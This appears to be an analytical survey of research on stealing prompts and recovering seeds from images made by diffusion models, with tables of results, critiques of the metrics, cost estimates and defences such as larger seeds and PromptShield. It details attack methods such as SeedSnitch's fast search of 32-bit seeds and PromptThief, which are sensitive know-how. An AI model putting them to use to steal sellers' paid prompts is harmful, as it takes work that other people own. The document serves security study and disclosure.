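Like FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. An encoder can also compute the latent from a finished picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has a latent of 64 by 64 cells with several numbers in each, and the starting noise has the same dimensions. The large shapes in the picture form early in the denoising, and the starting noise influences where they go. For example, the prompt "a dog" may produce a dog on the left facing the viewer with one noise grid and a dog asleep on the right with another.

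A search that generates pictures has to choose their starting noise. If this noise differs from the target's, even the correct prompt gives a picture with a different layout, and most image distances count that as an error. A wrong prompt may then score better than the correct one because its picture happens to have a layout closer to the target's. PEZ and GCG avoid this problem because they compare the target with a text rather than with a generated picture.

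Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, measured the size of this effect. They generated a picture from each of 1,000 prompts and made two altered versions. One kept the seed but changed a single style modifier, a phrase such as "cinematic lighting" or "oil painting". The other kept the prompt but changed the seed. They compared both versions with the original using three distance measures.

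One of these was LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which passes two pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses. It follows human judgement better than a comparison of raw pixels does. Despite its name, LPIPS is normally a distance, so lower values mean more similar pictures. These are the approximate medians:

| Distance | One style modifier changed | Seed changed |
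|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error between latents | 0.25 | 1 |
| LPIPS | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| CLIP distance (1 − CLIP similarity) | 0.12 | 0.19 |

All three distances are therefore usually larger for the right prompt with the wrong seed than for a slightly wrong prompt with the right seed. The difference is least clear for CLIP, where the two sets of scores overlap. In one of the paper's three examples, the CLIP distance was larger for the changed modifier (0.22) than for the changed seed (0.12). The experiment changed only one modifier at a time, so it does not show that the seed matters more than the whole prompt.

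### How close the noise has to be

To test how accurate the recovered noise must be, Mächtle and colleagues moved the noise gradually away from the original. Once the mean squared error exceeded about 0.1, the wrong noise changed the picture more than the wrong modifier did. For two noise grids with the usual variance of 1, this error is 2 × (1 − correlation), so the limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

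They then tried to find the noise by gradient descent. After 500 steps, the average error was 1.00, compared with 2.00 for noise from a random seed. They describe this as a substantial improvement, but say the estimate is still too far from the original. The improvement may not mean much, because a grid of zeros would also have an error of about 1 and contains no information about the noise. The search favoured estimates with the same variance as real noise, so its results may have been better than zeros, but we can't tell from the error alone.

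### How SeedSnitch recognises the right seed

The seed is easier to recover than the noise because there are far fewer possible seeds. Many image generators run on PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. When PyTorch creates noise on a computer's main processor, its default random number generator uses only the last 32 bits of the seed. That leaves 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different noise grids, even if the program accepts longer seeds. For example, the seeds 7 and 4,294,967,303 produce identical noise because they differ by 2³².

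Mächtle and colleagues found this weakness in ComfyUI, InvokeAI, the macOS version of AUTOMATIC1111 and some configurations of Hugging Face's Diffusers library. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5 restricted its seeds further, to numbers from 0 to 100,000.

Generating a picture for every seed would be hopeless. At one picture per second, it would take 136 years to try all 2³² seeds, and the attacker would need the prompt first. SeedSnitch, the program that Mächtle and colleagues wrote, generates no pictures at all. It encodes the target picture once to get its latent, z, creates the noise ε for each candidate seed, and computes

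error = average of (zᵢ − εᵢ)²

The seed with the smallest error is the answer. This works because the finished latent still resembles the noise it came from. Multiplying out the square gives

error = average of zᵢ² + average of εᵢ² − 2 × average of zᵢεᵢ

The first term is the same for every seed, and the second is always close to 1. The last term is close to zero for unrelated noise, but it lowers the error when the noise and the latent tend to be high and low in the same places.

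Goren, Katzir and colleagues (2025), in *NoisePrints*, found the same resemblance independently and proposed using it to prove who generated a picture. The creator keeps the seed secret and reveals it in a dispute. They measured the cosine between the latent and the true noise for several models. They also calculated a threshold that unrelated noise would pass with a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸:

| Model | Numbers in the latent | Average cosine with the true noise | Threshold |
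|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16,384 | 0.482 | 0.102 |
| SDXL | 65,536 | 0.431 | 0.051 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 262,144 | 0.197 | 0.026 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 262,144 | 0.202 | 0.026 |

At least 99% of the pictures from each model passed. The cosines for FLUX.1 are lower, but so is the threshold, because cosines that arise by chance get smaller as the number of dimensions grows. Goren and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026.

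Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, also matched generated pictures to their starting noise by distance alone. They generated 2,000 pictures per test, and the matching worked regardless of the number of denoising steps.

Researchers do not fully agree on why an image still resembles its starting noise after denoising, though the seed test requires only that it does. Goren and colleagues relate the resemblance to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. If denoising worked this way, each noise grid would become a picture fairly close to it. Staniszewski and colleagues cite work showing that diffusion models do this for simple distributions, but also work that contradicts it.

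### Testing half a million seeds a second

In a first test, Mächtle and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5, using seeds between 0 and 100,000. SeedSnitch found every seed, taking about 85 seconds per picture. At that rate, about 1,200 seeds per second, searching all 2³² seeds would take roughly 42 days.

A faster version searches the full range in about 140 minutes on two server processors:

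2³² / (140 × 60) = 4,294,967,296 / 8,400 ≈ 511,000 seeds per second

The program saves time by creating only part of the noise for most seeds. The noise for a 512 by 512 picture has 65,536 numbers here, and the first pass compares only the first 8,192, or an eighth. The program then takes the best 8,192 seeds and compares 32,768 numbers for each. It splits the seeds into blocks so that the processors can check many in parallel.

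The first pass can be imprecise because the true seed only has to be among the candidates that go on to the second pass, even if a few wrong seeds score higher. The approximation used earlier for FLUX.1's embeddings gives a cosine of about 0.07 for the best of 4.3 billion unrelated seeds when compared on 8,192 numbers. The true seed would usually score well above that if Stable Diffusion 3.5 behaves like the models in the table. Mächtle and colleagues found that using fewer numbers or keeping fewer candidates made the results worse.

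### Seeds of pictures on CivitAI

CivitAI is a website where people share AI-generated pictures, often with the prompt and seed. Mächtle and colleagues tested SeedSnitch on 895 pictures from the site that were made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and had public seeds. They mixed each true seed with 100,000 random ones, and SeedSnitch identified the true seed for about 95% of the pictures. The rate was 94% for the Large version of the model, 98% for Medium and 100% for Turbo.

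The researchers ran the full search of 2³² seeds on only 50 of the 895 pictures, chosen because the earlier test had shown that their noise came from the CPU. The search found all 50 seeds. The paper's claim that about 95% of seeds are recoverable in 140 minutes each therefore combines two experiments. This is reasonable, since 95% of the seeds were effectively within the 32-bit range and the full search made no mistakes.

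Mächtle and colleagues suspect that people had edited some of the remaining 5% or made them with another random number generator. Light editing alone may not hide a seed. In tests by Goren and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 2.0, more than 90% of pictures still passed the strict threshold after changes in brightness, compression and other processing, as long as the pictures kept reasonable quality. Cropping or rotating a picture disrupts the comparison because the latent no longer lines up with the noise, but all the cropped and rotated pictures passed again once the researchers undid the change.

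Some seeds would be easy to guess even without a fast search. A small group of seeds on CivitAI were below about 500, and people had probably typed these in by hand.

### PromptPirate

PromptPirate, from the same paper, uses the recovered seed to search for the prompt. It starts with a description of the subject, either known or written by a captioner, and looks for the style modifiers with a genetic algorithm:

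1. It creates 150 random sets of 3 to 12 modifiers and adds each set to the subject.
2. It generates a picture from each prompt with the recovered seed and measures the mean squared error between its latent and the target's.
3. It combines parts of the better sets and randomly replaces, adds or removes some modifiers. The best 5% pass unchanged into the next generation.
4. It repeats the process for 25 generations and returns the set with the lowest error.

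For each target, the search generates up to 3,750 pictures and takes about 62 minutes. It uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which needs a tenth as many denoising steps as the standard version.

Mächtle and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 100 pictures. PromptStealer predicts the subject and the modifiers with trained networks, while CLIP Interrogator and PH2P search for them. The researchers generated new pictures from the original and recovered prompts, using the same new seed for both rather than the original seed, and averaged the scores over five such seeds. This tests a prompt well because the recovered prompt has to work with noise that was not used in the search.

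The table gives LPIPS as a similarity, so higher is better. Text similarity is the CLIP similarity between the original and recovered prompts:

| Method | LPIPS, subject known | Text similarity, subject known | LPIPS, subject unknown | Text similarity, subject unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| PH2P | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
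| PromptPirate | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

PromptPirate's LPIPS similarity was 0.05 (11%) higher than the next best method's when the subject was known and 0.03 (8%) higher when it was not. Its scores varied between pictures by more than that, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.08. PromptStealer's wording was closer to the original in both tests.

The modifiers show the difference between producing a similar picture and recovering the prompt. One original prompt described a mage in an electrical force field and listed seven modifiers, including "mixed media", "digital art" and "8k". PromptPirate, which was given the subject, also returned seven modifiers, including "painted", "volumetric lighting" and "4k". None was identical to an original modifier, although several had a similar meaning.

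It is unclear how much of PromptPirate's lead comes from the seed. When Mächtle and colleagues repeated the search with a wrong seed on 50 prompts, the scores fell by an average of 5%. A loss of that size suggests that the correct seed is helpful, although they conclude that it is essential. If every candidate uses the same wrong noise, the layout error may be similar for all of them, so the search can still find the better modifiers. PromptPirate also had an advantage because its list of modifiers came from the same dataset as the test prompts. The list contained only modifiers found in at least 1% of the dataset's training prompts, so the method can't recover a rare modifier or a style that somebody described in their own words.

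The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the exact model, its settings and how it creates noise. Mächtle and colleagues consider this realistic because a few models dominate. In August 2025, only seven models appeared among the 50 most-liked uploads on CivitAI. An attacker could test each likely model in turn, or use a classifier to guess the model from the picture.

Seed recovery requires less than PromptPirate does. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) notes that comparing a picture with the noise from a seed requires only the encoder. Different models sometimes share an encoder. According to Goren and colleagues, DALL·E 3 has the same one as Stable Diffusion. An attacker would still need to know how DALL·E 3 creates its noise.

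### Running the denoising backwards

An attacker who cannot guess the seed can try to reconstruct the noise from the picture. This requires a deterministic sampler, a denoising procedure that adds no new randomness along the way. The best known is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), and the reverse procedure is DDIM inversion. Staniszewski and colleagues write one step of it as

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + (√(1 − ᾱₜ) − √(αₜ − ᾱₜ)) · ε(xₜ)

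x₀ is the latent of the finished picture, and the last x is the starting noise. αₜ sets how much of the picture remains after step t, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to that step. ε(xₜ) is the model's prediction of the noise in xₜ, and this prediction also depends on the prompt.

The equation is exact, but xₜ appears on both sides. To compute the noisier latent, the program needs the model's prediction for that same latent, which it does not have yet. DDIM inversion uses the prediction for the previous latent instead:

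ε(xₜ) ≈ ε(xₜ₋₁)

An example with a single number shows how the error grows. Suppose each denoising step subtracts a tenth of the current value, so that 1 becomes 0.9. Undoing the step exactly would require adding a tenth of 1, but only 0.9 is known, so the inversion adds a tenth of 0.9 and gets 0.99. After 50 denoising steps and 50 inverted ones, the starting value of 1 is recovered as 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. With 500 steps that each subtract a hundredth, it is recovered as about 0.95. Smaller steps reduce the error because neighbouring values differ less, but they take more computation.

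Staniszewski and colleagues found that the error in real models is largest in smooth areas such as sky, and that much of it arises in the steps closest to the finished picture. For DiT, which generates pictures from a given category, the first 10% of the inversion steps caused 60% of the total error in smooth areas. With SDXL and 100 steps, the recovered noise differed from the original by an average of 0.30 per number in smooth areas and 0.26 elsewhere, for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

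The recovered noise also retains traces of the picture. In random noise, correlations between nearby numbers should be close to zero. For SDXL, the strongest of these correlations averaged 0.036 in the original noise, 0.155 in the recovered noise and 0.637 in the pictures' latents.

These tests switched off guidance, a common setting that strengthens the effect of the prompt and adds more errors to the inversion. An attacker would also lack the prompt, which the equation requires. An imperfect reconstruction can still help recognise noise that is already on record. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) found that noise reconstructed with a private model's weights correlates with the true starting noise, and proposed using this as a watermark.

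Replacing the first 4% of the inversion steps with fresh random noise removes almost all of the unwanted correlations. The result looks much more like real noise and works better for editing pictures, which was Staniszewski and colleagues' goal. But it isn't closer to the original noise, because part of it is newly random.

### Dualin

*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines DDIM inversion with a separate search for the prompt. In this method, called Dualin, a vision-language model first describes the picture's content. CLIP then selects matching terms for the medium, style, lighting and quality from a fixed list. A language model combines these into several prompts, and Dualin keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the picture.

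In the second stage, Dualin runs DDIM inversion with an empty prompt, so the recovered noise does not depend on the recovered prompt. It then generates the copy from both. The whole process took about 19 seconds per picture, compared with 16 for VGD, which recovers only a prompt.

The tests used three text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and PixArt-α, with pictures from MS COCO, LAION and DiffusionDB. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas in two pictures, and identical pictures score 1. LPIPS is a distance here, so lower is better.

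| Pictures | Method | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | VGD | 0.804 | 0.475 | 0.212 |
| MS COCO | Dualin | 0.906 | 0.402 | 0.627 |
| LAION | VGD | 0.797 | 0.445 | 0.278 |
| LAION | Dualin | 0.892 | 0.392 | 0.618 |
| DiffusionDB | VGD | 0.806 | 0.458 | 0.303 |
| DiffusionDB | Dualin | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |

With the other two models, Dualin's CLIP similarity was between 0.903 and 0.937. The largest improvement was in SSIM, as expected from a method that recovers the layout. Dualin had an advantage in this comparison, though, because it used noise computed from the target itself as well as words, while the other methods used only words.

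### Why a close copy does not confirm the prompt

Liu and colleagues also tested the two stages separately:

| Input to the generator | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered prompt and noise | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Recovered prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Recovered noise only | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |

Without the recovered noise, Dualin did about as well as VGD. Without the recovered prompt, its LPIPS and SSIM scores were better than the full method's, and only its CLIP similarity was worse. The paper's text describes this drop in CLIP similarity as catastrophic and gives the value as 0.263, but 0.263 is the LPIPS value in the paper's table. Most of the close match in structure comes from the noise, though the prompt also contributes, since the example pictures made without it have distorted subjects.

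The paper's own formula helps explain this. It writes the copy as

copy = original + error of the inversion + change caused by the prompt

The second term is the difference between the original and a copy made with an empty prompt. If the inversion were perfect, the empty prompt would reproduce the picture exactly, whatever the original prompt was, so no other prompt could give a closer copy. In practice, a prompt may help to correct errors in the inversion, but a wrong prompt that fits the picture could also do this.

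The recovered noise can have this effect because it contains as many numbers as the picture's latent, so it can encode nearly everything in the picture. DDIM inversion can even produce noise for a photograph, which never had a starting noise or a prompt. MS COCO consists of photographs, and Dualin reproduced them almost as well as the generated pictures. Liu and colleagues had the original prompts for DiffusionDB, but they compared the recovered prompts with the pictures instead, so they did not measure how closely the recovered prompts matched the originals.

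A recovered seed provides better evidence because its 32 bits are far too few to hold the details of a picture. If a prompt and the true seed together reproduce a picture almost exactly, the prompt has probably captured what mattered in the original prompt, though the wording may still differ. Without the seed, it is better to test the prompt with new noise, as Mächtle and colleagues did, but this requires the original prompt for comparison.

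### Larger seeds and the response of developers

Mächtle and colleagues recommend a cryptographically secure random number generator, such as ChaCha20, with 256-bit seeds. Even with 64-bit seeds, the same two processors would need more than a million years to try every seed at 511,000 per second, provided the generator used all 64 bits.

ChaCha20 takes about eight times as long to create the noise, but this step accounts for at most 0.037% of the time needed to make a picture with the measured versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. PyTorch already has an extension for secure random numbers, but one of its modes does not let users set a seed, which they need to reproduce a picture, and the other still relies on a 32-bit seed.

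The larger range helps only if the program chooses the seed at random, because an attacker can still try the small numbers that people type in by hand. It does not protect pictures that are already public or prevent DDIM inversion, which does not use the seed.

The researchers reported the weakness to the developers and waited 45 days before publishing, following the disclosure process of CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws. By September 2025, Hugging Face had acknowledged the report and said it planned no immediate change but might include protections in a future release. The developers of Easy Diffusion, whose program chose seeds from too narrow a range, were discussing the problem with the researchers. The developers of the other projects had not yet replied.

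## Stolen prompts in prompt marketplaces

People sell prompts for image generators on marketplaces such as PromptBase. Sellers show pictures made with a prompt but hide its text until somebody pays. Prompt stealing means trying to work out the text from those pictures. The first programs trained to do this recover more of the wording than general-purpose tools do, but the recovered prompts produce pictures that are hardly closer to the originals. A newer program that tests its guesses on the generator produces much closer pictures, for less than the price of a typical prompt.

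### What sellers sell and what a thief needs

Finding a good prompt takes trial and error, and some generators charge for every attempt. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) report in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* that the designers of one software project's logo spent about $30 on DALL·E 2. People buy prompts to skip this work. Shen and colleagues estimated that PromptBase's top 50 sellers sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for $186,525, or roughly $4 each.

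To see what such prompts contain, the researchers collected 61,467 prompts and their pictures from Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images. They treated the text before the first comma as the subject, such as "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest", and each later phrase as a modifier, such as "diffuse lighting". The average prompt had 11 modifiers, and its subject took up less than a quarter of its length.

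Buyers often replace a prompt's subject and keep its modifiers, so they are buying a template, and a thief needs the same thing. The subject is easy to recover because anyone can see what the picture shows, and the thief will probably change it anyway. The modifiers are harder to see, and they must also work with other subjects. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the tool CLIP Interrogator added an actress's name that was not in the original prompt. Her face then appeared in three of the four new pictures, which would make the prompt a poor template for anyone else's portrait.

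### PromptStealer

The token searches described earlier start from scratch for every picture. PromptStealer, by Shen and colleagues, is instead trained on many pairs of pictures and prompts, after which it takes about a second per picture.

PromptStealer consists of two networks. The first is BLIP, which the researchers trained further to generate subjects in the style of prompt writers. The second is a classifier that assigns each of 7,672 known modifiers a probability based on the picture. PromptStealer adds every modifier with a probability above 0.6 to the subject.

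Shen and colleagues trained both networks on 80% of their collection and tested them on the rest. They measured text similarity, the CLIP similarity between the original and recovered prompts, and image similarity, the CLIP similarity between the original and newly generated pictures. They also measured the overlap between the two lists of modifiers:

overlap = (modifiers in both lists) / (different modifiers in the two lists together)

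If each list has ten modifiers and they share six, the overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43. That happens to be PromptStealer's average:

| Method | Text similarity | Modifier overlap | Image similarity | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| BLIP trained on the prompts | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| PromptStealer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |

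The overlap score counts only exact matches, so "digital art" and "digital painting" are scored as different. The human ratings come from two people who looked at ten target pictures, so they are weak evidence.

The test was probably also easier than a real theft. The researchers collected prompts by searching Lexica for the 50 most similar to each of 5,000 others, and they note that similar prompts probably come from the same user. They removed exact duplicates, but near-copies of test prompts may have remained in the training data. On 1,000 pictures from DiffusionDB, the overlap fell to 0.30, and on ten prompts from marketplaces it fell to 0.22. On those ten, PromptStealer's image similarity was 0.83, the same as for the retrained BLIP, which has no list of modifiers.

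Sellers who show several pictures make their prompts easier to steal. When PromptStealer combined the modifiers it found in several pictures from one prompt, text similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.77.

### Training a captioner to write prompts

In *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train one network to write the whole prompt, without a fixed list of modifiers. The same method also recovers prompts used to generate text and videos. For pictures, they use Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate images from a large number of known prompts, then fine-tune the captioning model BLIP-2 to return the prompt for each image.

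They then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the network writes prompts and receives a reward for good ones. The reward depends on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and runs of words two texts share:

reward = BLEU if BLEU is above 0.5, and BLEU − 1 otherwise

A prompt with a BLEU of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while one with a BLEU of 0.4 gets −0.6. The reward depends only on the prompt's wording, not the picture it produces. Ye and colleagues left the picture out because even the original prompt can produce very different pictures each time, which would make training unstable.

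On a set of user prompts, reinforcement learning aimed at accurate wording raised the BERTScore substantially, from 0.869 to 0.932, but the CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures only rose from 0.808 to 0.811. PromptStealer had a BERTScore of 0.853 and a CLIP similarity of 0.806.

In one of their examples, the original prompt described a woman with flowers painted on her face, in the style of Artgerm, Greg Rutkowski and Raymond Swanland. The recovered prompt was identical except that it replaced Swanland with Alphonse Mucha. In Shen and colleagues' Lexica data, "artgerm and greg rutkowski and alphonse mucha" is the third most common artist modifier, with 6,237 uses. The network probably guessed Mucha because it had learned that these names often appear together. Such guesses help to recover prompts because people copy popular phrases from one another, but they fail for the unusual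 choices that might make a prompt worth buying.

### Measuring a theft

Deng, Li and colleagues, in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, argue that earlier tests made prompt stealing look more successful than it was. They object most strongly to a score that compares the recovered prompt with the picture generated from it:

cos(T(recovered prompt), V(new picture))

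As before, T and V compute CLIP's embeddings of text and image. The formula includes neither the original prompt nor the original picture, so a thief who looked at a castle and recovered "a red apple" would still get a high score if the generator drew a good apple. Deng and colleagues add that CLIP learned from captions that mostly name objects, so it is a poor measure of whether a picture fits a phrase about style. In their Lexica data, this score had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with text similarity and image similarity.

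Comparing the recovered prompt with the original picture would be better but still misleading, because a search can easily find a prompt that CLIP scores higher than the true one.

Deng and colleagues keep text similarity and image similarity and add two other measures. One is style similarity, the cosine between two pictures' embeddings from the CSD network. CSD is trained to emphasise colours, textures and artistic styles over the objects in a picture, so the measure can also be used to test a template after the thief has changed the subject.

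The other measure, Prompt Significance (PS), combines wording and pictures:

PS = text similarity × (image similarity − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is the average image similarity between the target and pictures generated from unrelated prompts. The ceiling is the image similarity between the target and a new picture generated from the original prompt. It is below 1 because the two pictures start from different noise.

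Suppose that the text similarity is 0.6, the image similarity is 0.75, the baseline is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9. These values are invented. Then

PS = 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375

The recovered prompt gets an image similarity of 0.75. An unrelated picture would get 0.5, and even the true prompt would get only 0.9, so the recovered prompt covers 62.5% of the distance between those two scores. Multiplying by the text similarity then lowers the score because the wording is only partly right.

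The correction for the baseline is a clear improvement, and other studies of prompt inversion could use it. The multiplication is more questionable because it combines two different achievements in one score. A prompt with a text similarity of only 0.2 that reproduces the picture as well as the original would have a PS of 0.2, even though it would be very useful to a thief. A prompt with a text similarity of 0.9 that covers only 22% of the distance would also score about 0.2. Image similarity and text similarity are therefore more informative when reported separately.

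PS also scores the prompt as a whole, so it cannot show which words matter. To find out, Deng and colleagues remove one phrase at a time, generate a new picture and measure how much the result changes.

### Eight methods on Lexica prompts

Deng and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of prompts and pictures from Lexica. Three were general tools that can describe pictures: BLIP, CLIP Interrogator and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two black-box attacks, PromptStealer and the method of Ye and colleagues, had higher text similarity than these tools, but no significant advantage in image or style similarity. Of the three white-box methods, only textual inversion was significantly better than the best general tool.

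The paper's main results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Lexica show the same pattern:

| Method | Image similarity | Style similarity | Text similarity | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| PEZ | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PH2P | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Textual inversion | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
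| PromptStealer | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

PromptStealer does much better than a plain BLIP caption on every measure, so the claim that dedicated attacks bring no improvement is true only when they are compared with the stronger general tools. CLIP Interrogator is a demanding baseline because it looks for modifiers as well as a subject. Textual inversion matches the style best, but it gives the thief an embedding rather than text to type into another generator.

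Deng and colleagues also write that PromptStealer recovers only 9.88% of modifiers. This seems to be a misreading of Shen and colleagues' paper, where 9.88% is the share of distinct modifiers that occurred more than ten times (7,672 of 77,616). Those modifiers make up PromptStealer's vocabulary. The measured overlap between recovered and original modifiers was 0.43 on Lexica and 0.22 on the ten marketplace prompts.

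### Where the information goes

Deng and colleagues attribute the white-box methods' errors to the step from embeddings to words. A search may find an embedding that reproduces the picture, but the nearest real words may not reproduce it. The search also uses different starting noise from the original, which adds another error. Recovering the seed, where possible, would remove that error.

This explanation does not fit PEZ well, because PEZ generates no pictures during its search. PEZ probably scores low on text similarity because it has no prior that favours prompts a person would write.

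The black-box methods turn the picture into an embedding and the embedding into text. The embedding leaves out fine detail, and several texts may fit what remains. Training rewards matching the original wording but doesn't check which words change the picture. A network can therefore score well by returning common modifiers such as "highly detailed" while missing the one phrase that gives the picture its look. This explains why Ye and colleagues improved the wording so much more than the pictures.

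A fixed vocabulary also loses information. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that PromptStealer cannot return a modifier missing from its list. Captioners can similarly omit names. For example, BLIP captioned a picture of the comic-book hero Black Panther only as "a hero in all black costume".

### What a theft may cost

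A thief who wants to save money must spend less than the price of the prompt. Deng and colleagues put the average price at $3.99 and calculate the cost of a picture from Midjourney's $30 monthly plan. They count 900 fast pictures a month and another 4,320 slow ones, at ten minutes each:

$30 / (900 + 4,320) ≈ $0.006 per picture

$3.99 / $0.006 = 665 pictures

The limit of 665 assumes that the thief runs the slow mode day and night for the whole month. If the thief made only the 900 fast pictures, each would cost about 3.3 cents, and the price of the prompt would pay for about 120 of them. The limit does not apply to a thief who tests prompts on a free model at home, though the computer and electricity also cost money.

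PromptThief, Deng and colleagues' own program, stays well below both limits. It trains a vision-language model to write prompts, rewarding wording close to the original, then uses test pictures from the target generator to decide which of the model's suggestions to keep. Stealing one prompt takes 30 to 67 pictures and costs about $0.27. Training costs another $357, so a thief would have to steal about 96 average-priced prompts before saving any money.

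The table compares PromptThief with the best result that any other black-box method achieved on each measure:

| Prompts and generator | Image similarity | Style similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexica, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.89 (best other: 0.77) | 0.63 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.69) |
| Marketplaces, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.84 (0.78) | 0.59 (0.47) | 0.63 (0.58) |
| Marketplaces, DALL·E 3 | 0.89 (0.81) | 0.70 (0.53) | 0.71 (0.63) |

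Image similarity is the most convincing of these results, because the style and text similarity scores favour PromptThief. It uses style similarity to choose its words, and text similarity is part of its training reward. The marketplace tests used only ten prompts.

On Lexica, PromptThief and PromptStealer have the same text similarity, so PromptThief's higher PS (0.53 against 0.37) must come from greater image similarity. It finds prompts that reproduce the images better, but the scores don't clearly support the paper's claim that PromptThief's wording is much closer to the original.

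The method's advantage seems to come from the test pictures. Without them, the trained model reached an image similarity of 0.79 and a style similarity of 0.51, barely above CLIP Interrogator's 0.77 and 0.50. This supports the researchers' view that the older methods did worse because they never used the generator. When the researchers prepared a prompt with one generator and used it on another, the image similarity fell to about 0.80.

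PromptThief's prompts also work better as templates. When the researchers changed the subject to a young wife, a young husband or an elderly man, PromptThief's style similarity fell from 0.63 to between 0.51 and 0.53. PromptStealer's fell from 0.46 to between 0.22 and 0.27. CLIP Interrogator had the smallest drop, from 0.50 to between 0.41 and 0.43.

PromptThief does worst on realistic photographs. It tends to replace a detailed description of the light with "cinematic lighting", and in one example it left out a bookshelf in the background.

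Zhao and colleagues independently designed a similar attack. Their program, Prometheus, takes extra modifiers from captions of the target picture and tests them on a free local model that stands in for the seller's generator. They report that it raised the success rate by 25.0% over the best earlier attack, including on prompts for Midjourney and DALL·E. Deng and colleagues did not include Prometheus in their comparison, so their doubts about existing attacks do not cover it.

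### People guessing prompts

A thief could also just look at the picture and write a prompt. Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt and Circumstances*, asked 230 people to do this between December 2023 and March 2024. Each person saw ten pictures, five made from complete prompts on the website PromptHero and five from controlled prompts, which combined one of five subjects, such as a cat or an astronaut, with one to five modifiers.

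The researchers did not judge a guess by a single picture. They generated 50 pictures from each guess and 200 from the original prompt, and scored how similar the pictures were to the original prompt's output. A guess counted as a hit if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. This test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over s of |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

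F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of scores in each set that are at most s. For sets of 200 and 50 scores, the usual approximation gives a limit of about 0.215 on the gap between F₁ and F₂. If 60% of the original prompt's scores but only 30% of the guess's were at most some value, the gap would be 0.30 and the guess would fail. The true prompt should pass about 95% of the time.

For a second test, the researchers took the prompt that CLIP Interrogator found for the same picture and had GPT-4 merge it with the person's guess into at most 25 words. These are the hit rates:

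| Similarity measure | People, PromptHero prompts | People, controlled prompts | People with CLIP Interrogator and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image hash | 53.7% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| LPIPS | 9.8% | 22.9% | 18.6% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 7.6% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| CLIP, larger version | 7.2% | 7.1% | 5.8% |

The researchers set aside the image hash, which compares only coarse visual features, because it produces too many false matches. By the other measures, most guesses failed, and merging them with CLIP Interrogator's prompts made the results slightly worse. Trinh and colleagues report that people often recognised the subject but struggled with the modifiers.

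They conclude that prompts are fairly hard to guess this way. That is reasonable for people who get one attempt and never see what their prompt produces. The result is weaker evidence about a determined thief, who can generate a picture, compare it with the target and try again. It is also weak evidence about vision-language models, which can examine the target, because GPT-4 only merged two texts and saw no picture.

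### Two kinds of defence

After Shen and colleagues reported their attack, PromptBase gave sellers a tool for watermarking their pictures. Researchers have also tried altering the pictures so that programs misread them, and detecting pictures made with stolen prompts.

PromptShield, by Shen and colleagues, lets the seller make a small adversarial change to the picture that stops PromptStealer's classifier from recovering the artists' names. The overlap for artist modifiers fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and the human rating of the stolen pictures fell from 4.45 to 1.85. However, the seller needs white-box access to the thief's classifier, and the defence weakens if the thief trains on protected pictures.

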